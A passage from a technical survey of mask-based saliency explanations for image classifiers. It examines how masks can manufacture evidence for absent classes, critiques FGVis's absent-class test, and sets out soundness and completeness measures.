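Measurements by Wagner and colleagues suggest that the problem is more general. They blurred 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the same strength that Fong and Vedaldi had used and computed the entropy of the classifier's output. On ResNet50 the average was 3.22, compared with 5.09 for plain grey, so the network still favoured some classes after blurring. On GoogLeNet the blurred photographs and plain grey gave about the same entropy. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends checking that the blurred image no longer gives the target class a noticeable probability. This check works for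 a class that is present, but an absent class will usually pass it because its probability is already low before blurring.

Dabkowski and Gal change the reference every time they apply a mask, so an optimiser can't rely on one particular contrast. Half the time they use a strongly blurred copy of the image, and otherwise a random colour with added noise. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels with the value 0.8, fading the right one halfway to grey created an edge of 0.4. A darker reference of −0.8 would create an edge of 0.8, and a reference of 0.8 would create none. A false wheel made of many such edges would therefore look different each time the reference changed.

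The pattern becomes unreliable, but the average edge over these three references is still 0.4. Random references offer no protection for a linear classifier, because the average score over all references equals the score with the average reference. If that average is grey, the optimiser does as well as it would with a fixed grey. Dabkowski and Gal claim only that random colours make reliable artefacts "slightly harder" to produce, and they also add a smoothness penalty.

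No set of references suits every classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß used black, white and the average colour for ResNet-101, because plain images seemed to be uninformative to that network. For their vision transformer, a plain background was often evidence for specific classes, so they used a blurred copy of the image instead. A more realistic filling can also hide evidence. A network trained to fill gaps might replace a deleted wheel with a new one, which would make the wheel seem irrelevant to the score.

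### Teaching a network to leave the mask empty

In their main method, Dabkowski and Gal train a second neural network, the masking network, to produce a mask from a photograph and a class name in one pass, rather than optimising a separate mask for each photograph. The training objective rewards small, smooth masks that let the classifier recognise the class from the kept region but not from the rest of the photograph. Training used 250,000 photographs, and the finished network processes more than a hundred images per second.

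When training always supplied the true label, the masking network learned to ignore it and mark the most prominent object. Given a photo of a lizard and the label "limousine", it would presumably have produced a neat mask of the lizard. To prevent this, the revised training supplied a false label 30 percent of the time and, in those cases, applied only the penalty on mask area. The best answer to a false label is then an empty mask, which the network can give only by using the label.

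Inside the masking network, a filter compares the features at each position with a learned description of the requested class and weakens those that don't match. If nothing matches, the network has little left to build a mask from. Dabkowski and Gal show example photographs without an Irish setter or a street sign in which the masks for those classes are empty.

This is the only remedy here that explicitly trains the masking network on the right answer for absent classes, but that answer comes from human labels. When the label is false, the objective doesn't include the score of the classifier being explained, so the masking network is rewarded for an empty mask regardless of that classifier's output. In the photograph of the black sheep, the label "cow" is false, so this training would favour an empty mask even though ResNet50 detected a cow. An empty mask may therefore show only that the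 masking network itself did not detect a cow.

Dabkowski and Gal built their ImageNet masking network on a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise the dataset's classes, which makes this concern more serious. They acknowledge that the network may have biases of its own. They also obtained clear masks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, with a masking network that started from random weights, so pretraining is not essential. But the method still uses false labels, and each new classifier needs its own masking network.

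Dabkowski and Gal concede that a masking network could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks. They argue that this is difficult in practice because the network itself constrains the masks, making some patterns more likely than others.

### Filtering the gradient

Wagner and colleagues wanted maps detailed to the single pixel, which rules out coarse or smooth masks. Their defence in FGVis restricts the features that a masked image may produce inside the classifier. If a neuron detects a certain edge at a certain place, the masked image should not activate it more strongly than the original photograph did. Writing $h_i^l$ for the response of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the condition is

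$$0 \le h_i^l(e) \le h_i^l(x) \ \text{ if } h_i^l(x) \ge 0, \qquad h_i^l(x) \le h_i^l(e) \le 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A mask may weaken features that the photograph contains but should not strengthen them or add others. The constraint applies after every nonlinear step except the final classification layer.

FGVis applies this condition through the gradient. During the backward pass, an error signal $\bar\gamma_i^l$ arrives at each neuron, which tells the optimiser how a change in the neuron's response would affect the objective. The filter multiplies it by 1 if the response lies within its bounds and by 0 if it doesn't:

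$$\gamma_i^l = \bar\gamma_i^l \cdot [h_i^l(e) \le b_u] \cdot [h_i^l(e) \ge b_l]$$

Here $b_u$ is the larger of 0 and $h_i^l(x)$, and $b_l$ is the smaller of the two. A ReLU neuron, which sets negative values to zero, always has a lower bound of 0, so only the upper bound matters:

| Response to the photograph | Response to the masked image | Signal arriving | Signal passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
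| 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last row shows the edge that a mask created between two equally bright pixels. The neuron's response to the photograph was 0, so the filter blocks any signal to strengthen the edge. It would also block a signal to weaken the edge, because the rule depends only on the neuron's response, not on the signal's sign. The filter therefore doesn't remove the edge, and a masked image can still violate the condition.

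Wagner and colleagues considered two more direct ways to enforce the condition. A penalty for violations would have needed another hand-set weight. An extra layer that cuts every response down to its bound would have enforced the condition exactly, but it would also have changed the classifier they wanted to explain. If such a layer reduced the 0.4 to 0, the resulting probability would come from the altered network, and the original classifier might score the same masked image quite differently. They instead changed only the backward pass, so anyone can test the explanation by giving the masked image to the unmodified classifier and reading its score.

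The filter has no effect on a purely linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons to restrict. A deep network has some of the same weakness in its last layer, which adds up features with positive and negative weights. Suppose that in the lizard photograph a curled tail adds 2 to the limousine score because it resembles a wheel, a straight branch adds 1, and scaly skin subtracts 8, for a total of −5. Even if every bound held exactly, a mask could raise the score to 3 by removing the scales and keeping the tail and the branch. The bounds would prevent any higher score, but they would still allow the mask to delete evidence against a class.

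The filter also changes maps for classes that are present. In a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, FGVis produced a recognisable agama with the filter and a much sparser pattern without it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered optimiser had added new structures to keep fewer pixels. For absent classes, they report that the filter almost always prevents a false explanation, though the strength of this evidence depends on the design of the test.

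The filter requires access to every layer of the classifier and assumes that a response of zero carries the least information. Wagner and colleagues tested it on four convolutional networks. A vision transformer passes information between parts of the image through attention, using weights that add up to one, so removing one part increases the weights of others. Applying the filter to a transformer would therefore require deciding which increases count as new evidence.

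### Masking edges instead of pixels

In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) equate false evidence with artificial edges. Their method, ShearletX, represents the photograph as a sum of shearlets, which are small, elongated ripples with different positions, widths and orientations. Each shearlet has a coefficient that measures how strongly the photograph contains it. The optimiser masks these coefficients, and the program converts the result back into a picture.

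A pixel mask can create an edge on a plain wall by jumping from 1 to 0. A shearlet mask can't do this in the same way, as Kolek and colleagues set out to prove. They model a photograph as a continuous image with unlimited detail and describe its edges by the wavefront set, $\mathrm{WF}(x)$, which lists every position and direction at which the image changes sharply. If $\hat{x}$ is the image after masking, their theorem states

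$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat{x}) \subset \mathrm{WF}(x)$$

so every edge in the masked image was already in the original. The argument looks at ever finer shearlets. Where the image has no edge, their coefficients shrink towards zero faster than any power of the shearlet's width. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so they shrink at least as fast as before, and the place still has no edge.

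The proof treats the coefficients of the masked image as identical to the masked coefficients, a step that needs more support. The two are identical in an orthonormal system such as the one in WaveletX, a simpler version of the method for which Kolek and colleagues prove a similar theorem. But the digital shearlet system has 49 coefficients for every colour value, and most ways of changing them independently don't correspond to any image. The theorem may still hold, but it would need a different justification. Real photographs also have a limited number of pixels, so the theorem can only be a guide to their behaviour.

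Kolek and colleagues therefore measured artificial edges with a hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\#\big(\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph}\big)}{\#\big(\text{edge pixels in the photograph}\big)}$$

If a photograph has 10,000 edge pixels and the explanation contains 2,000 edge pixels that the photograph lacks, the score is 0.2. Kolek and colleagues computed this score for 500 ImageNet photographs on the network ResNet18. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high scores, and one produced an artificial barn. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the masks without smoothness constraints. According to Kolek and colleagues, a score of around 0.01 means very few visible artificial edges.

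Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of class probability each explanation retained by the share of the image's information it kept. The free pixel masks scored best on one version of this measure, but the researchers disqualified them because of their artificial edges. A test that rewards only retaining a high class probability with little information can therefore favour the method that adds the most evidence not found in the image.

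The hallucination score relies on an edge detector that uses shearlets, as ShearletX does, so it may miss faults that the two share. The score also counts a harmless new outline around a real object as a hallucination.

More importantly, a mask can create false evidence without adding edges, by choosing which existing ones to keep. Kolek and colleagues show a photograph of clothes hangers that a network had misclassified as a crab, in which ShearletX kept edges that look like a crab. In a football, it kept edges that look like an iron. Since the network had predicted these classes, the pictures may faithfully explain its mistakes. But they show that the edges of one object can form another, and an optimiser could select edges in the same way for a class the network had not predicted. In the linear illustration, keeping only the shearlet coefficients that raise the limousine score would again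 remove all the evidence against a limousine. ShearletX can also distort colours where the classifier doesn't depend on them.

### Fine detail or protection

Vision transformers divide a photograph into square patches, which provide a natural coarse mask. In the common model ViT-B/16, each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels. With one mask value per patch, $k$ is 256, and by the earlier calculation the gain from random contributions shrinks twentyfold. *DD-CAM* (2026) searches for a small sufficient set of patches using delta debugging, a software testing technique that removes parts of an input and checks whether the result stays the same. For transformers, it removes the internal representations of patches just before the network's last block, so it can't draw patterns in the pixels.

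A patch that matters at this late stage may not be where the evidence came from. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) compares each patch's representation with the one the network uses for classification. In a ViT-B/16, the best-matching patches were mostly background, and hiding up to 70 percent of a photograph's patches, starting with the best matches, did not reduce accuracy. The paper concludes that information about the object had spread into the background during training. A map of late representations could therefore mark the sky behind a correctly classified bird, even though the sky's pixels contributed almost nothing to the prediction.

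Coarse maps are detailed enough for many questions. The Oregon State group divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7-by-7 grids and searched for small sets of cells that kept at least 90 percent of the classifier's original confidence. A fifth of the image was enough for about 80 percent of the photographs.

Other questions depend on details that a coarse mask would miss. FGVis can mark the wires of a fence, and ShearletX can separate a harp from the child playing it. In photographs of the retina, Wagner and colleagues detected small red dots, an early sign of diabetic eye disease, with a sensitivity of 86 percent. A method based on coarse activation maps reached 50 percent under the same overlap rule, though it did better on the larger kinds of damage. Finer masks can also take longer to compute. On one small network, ShearletX took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for smooth masks.

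The Oregon State group tested what a detailed map showed instead of trusting it. They had trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted the chest, as a doctor would expect, but the finer map from iGOS++ sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. When the group blurred the chest and left the character visible, the network still classified the image as COVID-19.

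## Testing an explanation method with absent classes

A direct way to test whether a constraint works is to choose an absent class and check whether the optimiser can still produce an explanation for it. Wagner and colleagues ran this test on FGVis in 2019, with and without its gradient filter. The resulting percentages are weaker evidence about the filter than they appear to be.

### The FGVis test

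Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is not used for training. They considered only photographs whose true class received a probability of at least 0.995. As a stand-in for an absent class, they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. They then ran the generation game with the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ set to zero.

Without the filter, the optimiser generated the absent class for every photograph on all four networks. With the filter, it did so for two photographs on VGG16 and none on the other three networks. On a poster about the same work, Wagner and colleagues call these success rates the accuracy of the adversarial explanations, which suggests that a run counted as a success if the network rated the absent class above every other class.

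Wagner and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of an agama, using "limousine" as the absent class and VGG16 as the network. With the filter, the explanation for "limousine" is plain grey. Without it, the optimiser produces a picture made mostly of artificial structures, which VGG16 classifies as a limousine with a probability of 1. The structures are so faint that the mask had to be amplified sevenfold to show them. The filtered explanation for "agama" shows a recognisable lizard, so the filter doesn't simply turn every explanation grey.

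Wagner and colleagues also ran the test on a uniformly black image, the same input from which the unfiltered optimiser produced an iguana. They tried 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets on each network.

| Network | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Black image, no filter | Black image, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
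| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

For the black image, 0.1 percent is a single class. For the photographs, zero successes in 1,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Why the test has this design

The confidence condition makes it unlikely that the photograph contains the target. If the true class has a probability of at least 0.995, the other 999 classes share at most 0.005, so the least likely of them has a probability of at most about five in a million. The condition also excludes misclassified photographs such as the one with the black sheep, for which a full map of an absent class is probably correct. The test therefore does not measure how the method performs on photographs that confuse the classifier, which are often the ones people want explained.

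Turning off the sparsity penalty makes this a harder test of the filter. FGVis normally tries 13 values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-10}$. With any nonzero $\lambda$, a mask might stay empty because revealing pixels would increase the penalty more than it improved the limousine score, and the empty mask would be wrongly attributed to the filter. With $\lambda$ at zero, the optimiser can reveal any amount of the photograph without penalty.

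However, nothing then pushes stray mask values back to zero. FGVis divides each gradient by its largest value and multiplies it by a learning rate of 0.1, so even a weak gradient can move some mask value by 0.1 in one step. A filtered run could therefore end with a busy mask that the network doesn't classify as a limousine, and it would still appear in the table as a success for the filter. The percentages measure whether the optimiser reached the absent class, while the evidence that the map is empty comes from the agama illustration.

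Wagner and colleagues also had to exclude the class that the network predicts for the empty image. A classifier ranks some class first even for plain grey, and if that class were the target, a mask of zeros would produce it without any optimisation. When the least likely class was this one, they used the second least likely instead. For the black image, they excluded the class predicted for black too, because a mask of ones reproduces that image exactly. This left 998 of the 1,000 classes to test.

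An empty map is the right answer if evidence for a class means something visible in the photograph. A toy experiment in *What is Missing?* shows that this assumption can fail. A small network sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel, and its output for the class "no green pixel" is positive when there is none and negative otherwise. If an image contains a green pixel, "no green pixel" is an absent class, but a mask that hides the pixel produces an image that belongs to that class. The test would count this as adversarial evidence, although the mask shows exactly how the network works. Leaving out the class predicted for grey removes the simplest cases, but the test could still make this mistake with a class that depends partly on something being missing.

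### The least likely class

Even the least likely class may have some evidence in the photograph. Wagner and colleagues assume that this explains the two successes on VGG16, because the network gave both explanations low confidence. They may be right, but they report no separate check, and a filter that let through a little adversarial evidence could give the same result. If we accept their assumption unchecked, we can excuse any failure of the filter in the same way.

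The black image avoids this doubt because it contains no evidence for an iguana or any other class. It also covers nearly every class rather than only the least likely one. But it is an easy case for the filter, which allows only features that the original image activates, because a uniform image activates very few. We would expect almost no successes on it even if the filter blocked too much.

The least likely class may also be easy for the filter, because the photograph's own features support that class least, and masking has few features to use once new ones are ruled out. A more similar class would be harder. In the agama photograph, the optimiser might satisfy the filter and still reach another kind of lizard by hiding the few features that distinguish the two. But then the correct map isn't clearly empty, because the two lizards share real features. A test whose correct answer is certain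 therefore tends to be easy for a defence to pass.

Attack research has a similar asymmetry between targeted and untargeted attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used randomly chosen target classes for their ImageNet attacks, because reaching a given class is harder for an attacker than causing any mistake. (This is David Wagner, not the Wagner of FGVis.) They note that attacks that may end in any wrong class are harder to defend against. The FGVis test gives the optimiser one target per photograph, so it examines the case that is easier to defend.

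### When a failed search proves little

The filter prevents false explanations by changing the gradients that the optimiser follows. If the optimiser then fails to reach "limousine", either no mask can reach it without adding features, or such masks exist but the altered gradients don't lead to them.

Athalye and colleagues found this problem in defences against adversarial examples. They examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven had obfuscated gradients, meaning that successful attacks existed but following the gradient didn't find them. Some included steps with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to overcome these obstacles, and broke six of the seven defences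 completely and the seventh partially.

One of their attacks targets defences that clean each image before classification, using a step that has no gradient. The attacker runs the cleaning step as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass acts as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to find adversarial examples. FGVis also changes only the backward pass, but it starts from a useful gradient and removes parts of it.

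The filter removes more than its description suggests. If a ReLU neuron gives no response to the photograph, no signal passes through it, whether or not the masked image activates it. When the masked image activates the neuron, the filter blocks the signal. When it doesn't, the ReLU blocks the signal, because a small change in a negative input leaves the output at zero. The optimiser therefore gets no information about whether a change to the mask would switch the neuron on, and may switch it on by accident while following signals from other neurons.

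The starting point adds to the problem. In the generation game the first masked image is almost plain grey, so many neurons that the photograph would activate are inactive. These neurons also pass no signal until the mask reveals enough to activate them. The preservation game starts from nearly the full photograph, where they are already active, so it should give a filtered optimiser more signal to use. A stricter test of the filter would therefore also use that starting point. Wagner and colleagues report only the generation game, which they consider especially vulnerable because it adds information step by step.

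The comparison with obfuscated gradients is limited because nobody is attacking FGVis in this test. An attacker can choose any search, so a defence that misleads only one kind of attack is useless. A user who runs the filtered search sees only what that search finds, so a hampered search is good enough if the aim is just to avoid forming a limousine from the pixels of a lizard. But Wagner and colleagues make the stronger claim that a filtered explanation contains only features of the original photograph. A hampered search could have produced the same table even if that claim were false, and it might also miss real evidence.

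Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that a search is hampered. A one-step attack may do better than one with many small steps, an attack without full access may do better than one with it, or an attack that can change the image without limit may sometimes fail. For FGVis, the unfiltered runs show that every target can be reached on the same networks with the same kind of mask, but it is still unknown whether all of these solutions break the filter's bounds.

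The absence of warning signs would not be conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. Failed attacks in general have often been unreliable evidence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence.

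### Searching again without the filter

A better test would show whether the filter works by keeping neurons within their bounds or by hampering the search. One way is to optimise a mask for "limousine" with ordinary gradients, give the masked image to the network, and compare each neuron's response with its response to the original photograph. If the unfiltered masks push many neurons far beyond their bounds, they rely on added features, as Wagner and colleagues suppose. If the neurons stay mostly within their bounds, the filter must succeed in the test by hampering the search.

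A researcher can also look for masks that satisfy the bounds by adding a penalty for violations to the ordinary objective and raising it gradually. Having to set the penalty's weight by hand matters less in a test than in FGVis itself, because the researcher can try many weights and needs only one mask that scores highly as a limousine and stays within the bounds. Such a mask would show that the bounds themselves allow false explanations. Finding one is plausible because, in the earlier example of a lizard whose scales count against a limousine, hiding the scales was enough to turn a negative score positive.

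A search without gradients can't suffer from a misleading gradient. It proposes a mask, runs the network forward, discards the mask if any neuron exceeds its bound by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise keeps it if the score has risen. But such searches are weak when there are many values to choose. In the linear illustration, where the photograph scored −5 and the best mask scored 75, a mask that keeps each pixel with a probability of one half scores about −2.5 on average. Even the best of 100,000 such masks would score only about −1.6. The search is more likely to succeed with a coarse mask of a few hundred values. If it finds a false explanation, that is strong evidence against the filter, but failure to find one is only weak evidence in the filter's favour.

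Another check is to plant a solution and see whether the search finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes this for attacks. The researcher copies the defence as closely as possible, but plants an adversarial example in the copy, and then runs the same attack on it. An attack that misses the planted example can't show that the original defence is robust.

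For FGVis, we could paste a small limousine into a corner of the lizard photograph. We would first confirm that the network recognises the limousine when the rest of the image is grey, which means that a suitable mask exists. The filter should allow most of the limousine's features, since they are now in the photograph. If the filtered search still returns nothing for "limousine", we can conclude little from its failure on the original photograph. This test resembles the absent-class test more closely than an ordinary photograph of a limousine would, because the target is a minor object in a scene that favours another class.

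### Cropping instead of masking

All these checks still use masks, which can draw patterns. Dabkowski and Gal avoid this by cropping. They find the smallest rectangle that contains the whole marked region, cut it out of the original photograph, enlarge it to the network's input size, and run the classifier on it. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the target class for the crop, the score is

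$$s = \log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big) - \log p$$

Lower scores are better. A crop that covers a quarter of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores about −1.16. The floor of 0.05 prevents tiny crops from dominating the result.

A false limousine should do very badly on this measure. If the marks are scattered across the lizard photograph, the crop is the whole photograph, so $\log a$ is zero. Under the confidence condition, the limousine probability is at most about five in a million, so the score is at least 12.2. By comparison, the average scores that Dabkowski and Gal measured for the true class on GoogLeNet were 0.284 for hand-drawn boxes around the objects, 0.318 for their masking network, 0.451 for gradient maps, and 1.366 for the whole image.

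Cropping protects against adversarial patterns because four numbers define a rectangle, while an FGVis mask has 150,528 values. The crop keeps the original pixels inside the rectangle, which removes the mask's fine pattern but also means cropping can't test fine detail. Two small marks in opposite corners produce a crop of the whole image, and a crop around a fence includes everything behind it. Enlarging the crop can also make one object resemble another, for example if a lizard's curled tail fills the frame and looks like a wheel. A sharp rise in a crop's limousine probability is worth investigating because the classifier may be responding to a real resemblance. Cropping is therefore a good way to examine cases like the two successes on VGG16.

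For fine masks, the hallucination score of Kolek and colleagues can help detect added edges, but not false evidence made from existing edges. In their comparison of methods, they mark a score of 20 percent as a reference level.

### Why present classes are needed too

A method that always returns a grey picture would score 0.0 percent on every network in the FGVis test. The test therefore needs a control in which the target class is present and the method has to find it under the same settings.

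Wagner and colleagues provide part of this control. They show recognisable explanations for many present classes, and in photographs with two objects they obtained a separate map for each object, such as a soccer ball and the elkhound partly behind it. They also used the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, which is scored by the area under the curve of the falling probability, so lower is better. FGVis scored 0.064 on both ResNet50 and VGG16, while the best competing method scored 0.108 and 0.098 respectively. The filtered search clearly works for present classes in the deletion game, although removing scattered single pixels can create patterns that lower the probability by themselves.

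However, the absent-class test used the generation game, and Wagner and colleagues don't report how often the filtered version reaches the true class. A rate near 100 percent would make the near-zero rates for absent classes much more convincing. If the rate were 60 percent, the search would often fail even with plenty of evidence, so a failure to find a limousine would mean less.

### Transformers and vision-language models

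No published study appears to have repeated the absent-class test on vision transformers or on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The closest is *HyenaPixel* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2024), which applied FGVis with its filter to several newer networks, including some with attention, and restricted the outputs of the activation layers. It explained only the predicted class and shows results for one photograph of a dog. The maps were smoother and denser than those for older convolutional networks. In networks with attention, they also covered areas with little information, such as the roof of a house. The method therefore runs on such networks, but we don't know whether the filter still blocks absent classes there.

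*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) reports a related test with another kind of explanation. It studies CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and measures how much each word and image region together contribute to the score. The contribution was positive in 97.1 percent of cases when the word and region referred to the same object, and negative in 65.6 percent when they referred to different objects. Replacing an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one mostly lowered the contribution of the matching region. So if a method allows negative values, the expected map for an absent class may be negative rather than empty.

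*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs ordinary photographs with questions for which the image should not matter, such as "What is 20 + 30?" The method under test traces connections inside the model using transcoders, which are trained to replace parts of a network and are easier to interpret than the parts they replace. It found hardly any connection between the image and the answer. This design avoids the need to decide whether an object is absent, but it is an easier test than asking about a limousine, because answering the question doesn't require the image.

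With these models, a tester also has to check the model's own answer about the picture. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found that such models often treat something mentioned only in the text as part of the image. If the model answers as though there were a limousine, a full map may faithfully explain its mistake, as with the black sheep. Kim and colleagues also found neurons that consistently signal when a word has no visual support, so a model can contain the information that an object is missing and still answer as if it were there.

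### A protocol

The following procedure adds the missing controls to the FGVis test. It works for any method that optimises a mask, although step 5 requires access to the network's neurons.

1. **Choose the photographs.** Take 1,000 photographs whose true class has a probability of at least 0.995, and a smaller set without this condition. Add a uniform image that differs in colour from the reference image.
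2. **Choose the targets.** For each photograph, use the true class, the least likely class, and a random class that people have confirmed is absent. Exclude the class that the network predicts for the reference image. For the uniform image, try every class except the ones predicted for that image and for the reference.
3. **Run the method with and without its defence.** Use the same settings for every target, turn off the sparsity penalty, and start from both an empty and a full mask, with several random starts each. If the undefended search rarely reaches the absent classes, it is too weak to test the defence.
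4. **Record the values before rescaling.** Note the target's raw score and probability, whether it became the top class, and how far the mask moved from its starting values. Repeat some runs with the ordinary sparsity penalty to see whether the map is actually empty.
5. **Search in other ways.** Optimise without the defence and measure how far the neurons exceed their responses to the original photograph. Then penalise these violations, and finally try a coarse mask without gradients.
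6. **Plant some evidence.** Paste a small object of the target class into some of the photographs and check that the defended search finds it.
7. **Examine every success for an absent class.** Crop the marked region from the original photograph and classify it. If the crop also gets a high probability, the classifier may be responding to real evidence. If the probability collapses, suspect the mask.
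8. **Report the rates together.** Give the success rates for true, planted and absent classes side by side. A low rate for absent classes supports the defence only if the rates for true and planted classes are high.

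## Requiring that false labels cannot be supported

An explanation method should succeed for classes that are present in the image and fail for absent ones. These two demands correspond to completeness and soundness in logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can prove no false one. A system that proves everything is complete but worthless, because its proofs don't help us distinguish true statements from false ones.

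Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, apply these terms to saliency maps. They treat a map as a proof of the statement "the network gives this image this label". Completeness then requires that some explanation can support a true label, and soundness that no explanation can support a false one. (In formal verification, as in *FAME* (2026), the same words describe the program that checks an explanation.)

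### What the usual check leaves out

The usual way to check a map is to keep its highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey and run the network again. If the network still predicts the same label, the kept pixels seem to have caused the prediction. Gupta and colleagues object that the positions of the grey pixels can themselves carry a signal. The check also tests only completeness, because it does not examine whether the same method could support a different label.

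A toy classifier with two labels, "lizard" and "limousine", shows the gap. Its input is a row of six pixels, which contribute +2, −1, +2, −1, +2 and −1 to a total $t$. Grey pixels contribute nothing, and the probability of "lizard" is $1/(1+e^{-t})$.

| Pixels kept | Total | Lizard | Limousine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| The three positive ones | 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| The three negative ones | −3 | 4.7% | 95.3% |

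The mask for "lizard" passes the usual check because the classifier still chooses that label, with higher confidence than it had on the full picture. But the same method can keep the three negative pixels and support "limousine" at 95.3 percent, the same confidence that the full picture gave "lizard". Someone who saw only a masked picture and its score couldn't tell which label the classifier had chosen for the full picture.

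### Scoring both requirements

Gupta and colleagues measure how well a map $m$ supports a label $a$ by revealing the pixels of an image $x$ in the order that the map ranks them, against a grey background. The average probability of the label over all stages is $g(x,a,m)$. They compare it with $f(x,a)$, the probability that the network gives the label on the full image:

$$\alpha = \min\Big\{\frac{\max(g,\epsilon_1)}{f},\,1\Big\} \qquad\qquad \beta = \min\Big\{\frac{\max(f,\epsilon_2)}{g},\,1\Big\}$$

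The completeness score $\alpha$ falls when the map supports a label less strongly than the full image does, and the soundness score $\beta$ falls when the map supports it more strongly. The small constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ stop labels with negligible probabilities from dominating the result. The method's score for each image is its score on the worst label.

In the toy case, if we replace $g$ with the masked picture's probability and ignore the constants, completeness is 1 for both labels. Soundness is 0.95 for "lizard" but only $0.047/0.953$, or about 0.05, for "limousine".

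Real networks behave in much the same way. One network gave a small photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". Gupta and colleagues optimised a mask for each label, with a penalty on roughness. With these masks, the average probability $g$ was about 0.90 for "bird" and 0.71 for "frog".

They then compared several methods on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their own method optimises a coarse, smooth mask and fills the removed area with pixels from random training photographs.

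| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same with a weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same with a full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same with grey filling | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Weakening the smoothness penalty or using a finer mask raised completeness by 0.02 or 0.03 but lowered soundness by about 0.2. The older measures, including the deletion test and the cropping score, slightly favoured the rougher or finer masks. A researcher who relied on those measures would therefore have chosen the masks that most easily support false labels.

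Soundness is not enough on its own either. A random map scored higher on it than Fong and Vedaldi's method because a random map supports every label badly. Another masking method matched the best soundness score by returning the mask for the network's top label, whatever label the user requested. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. They now also check completeness on labels other than the top one, where returning the top label's mask scores badly.

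These scores treat a label as "true" if the network gives it a high probability, so nobody has to decide what the photograph shows. If a network mistakes a black sheep for a cow, a method has to support "cow" to be complete. This definition is a drawback when a photograph contains two objects. Gupta and colleagues show pictures of elephants and zebras in which the network gave one animal nearly all the probability, although their method found a sensible mask for each. Under the formula, a good mask for the other animal would count as unsound. Gupta and colleagues leave images with several correct labels as an open question.

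### Why smoothing helps

Fong and Vedaldi smoothed their masks to avoid artefacts. Gupta and colleagues point out that something that looks like an artefact to us may still affect the network's output, so a mask's appearance is a poor reason to smooth it. A better reason is soundness, the requirement that masks cannot support false labels.

Suppose a mask in the toy case may keep only two neighbouring pixels. Every such pair sums to +1, which gives "lizard" 73 percent, so no pair supports "limousine". But the region must not be too small, because a single negative pixel would give "limousine" 73 percent.

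Gupta and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. They shuffle the $d$ inputs into a random order and allow only masks that keep a single unbroken run. If the classifier's margin (how clearly its score favours the right label, after scaling) is $\gamma$, then runs of length on the order of $\log(d)/\gamma^2$ can support the right label but, with high probability, not the wrong one. As with coarse masks, evidence for the right label adds up over a run, while chance contributions largely cancel. The logarithm accounts for the many places where a run could start. For 150,528 inputs and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,200 inputs, up to a constant factor.

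The shuffling is essential because it spreads the evidence against the right label evenly. In a photograph, that evidence may be concentrated in one patch, such as a curled tail that resembles a wheel, which a smooth mask can select. Measurements on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The strongest smoothness penalty raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57, still far short of 1, and lowered completeness from 0.92 to 0.77.

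### Masks that encode the label

A mask can support a label without showing any evidence for it if the classifier has learned to infer the label from the mask itself. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this problem in methods that train two networks together. A selector network sees the whole image and chooses a few pixels, which serve as the explanation, and a predictor network has to name the class from those pixels alone.

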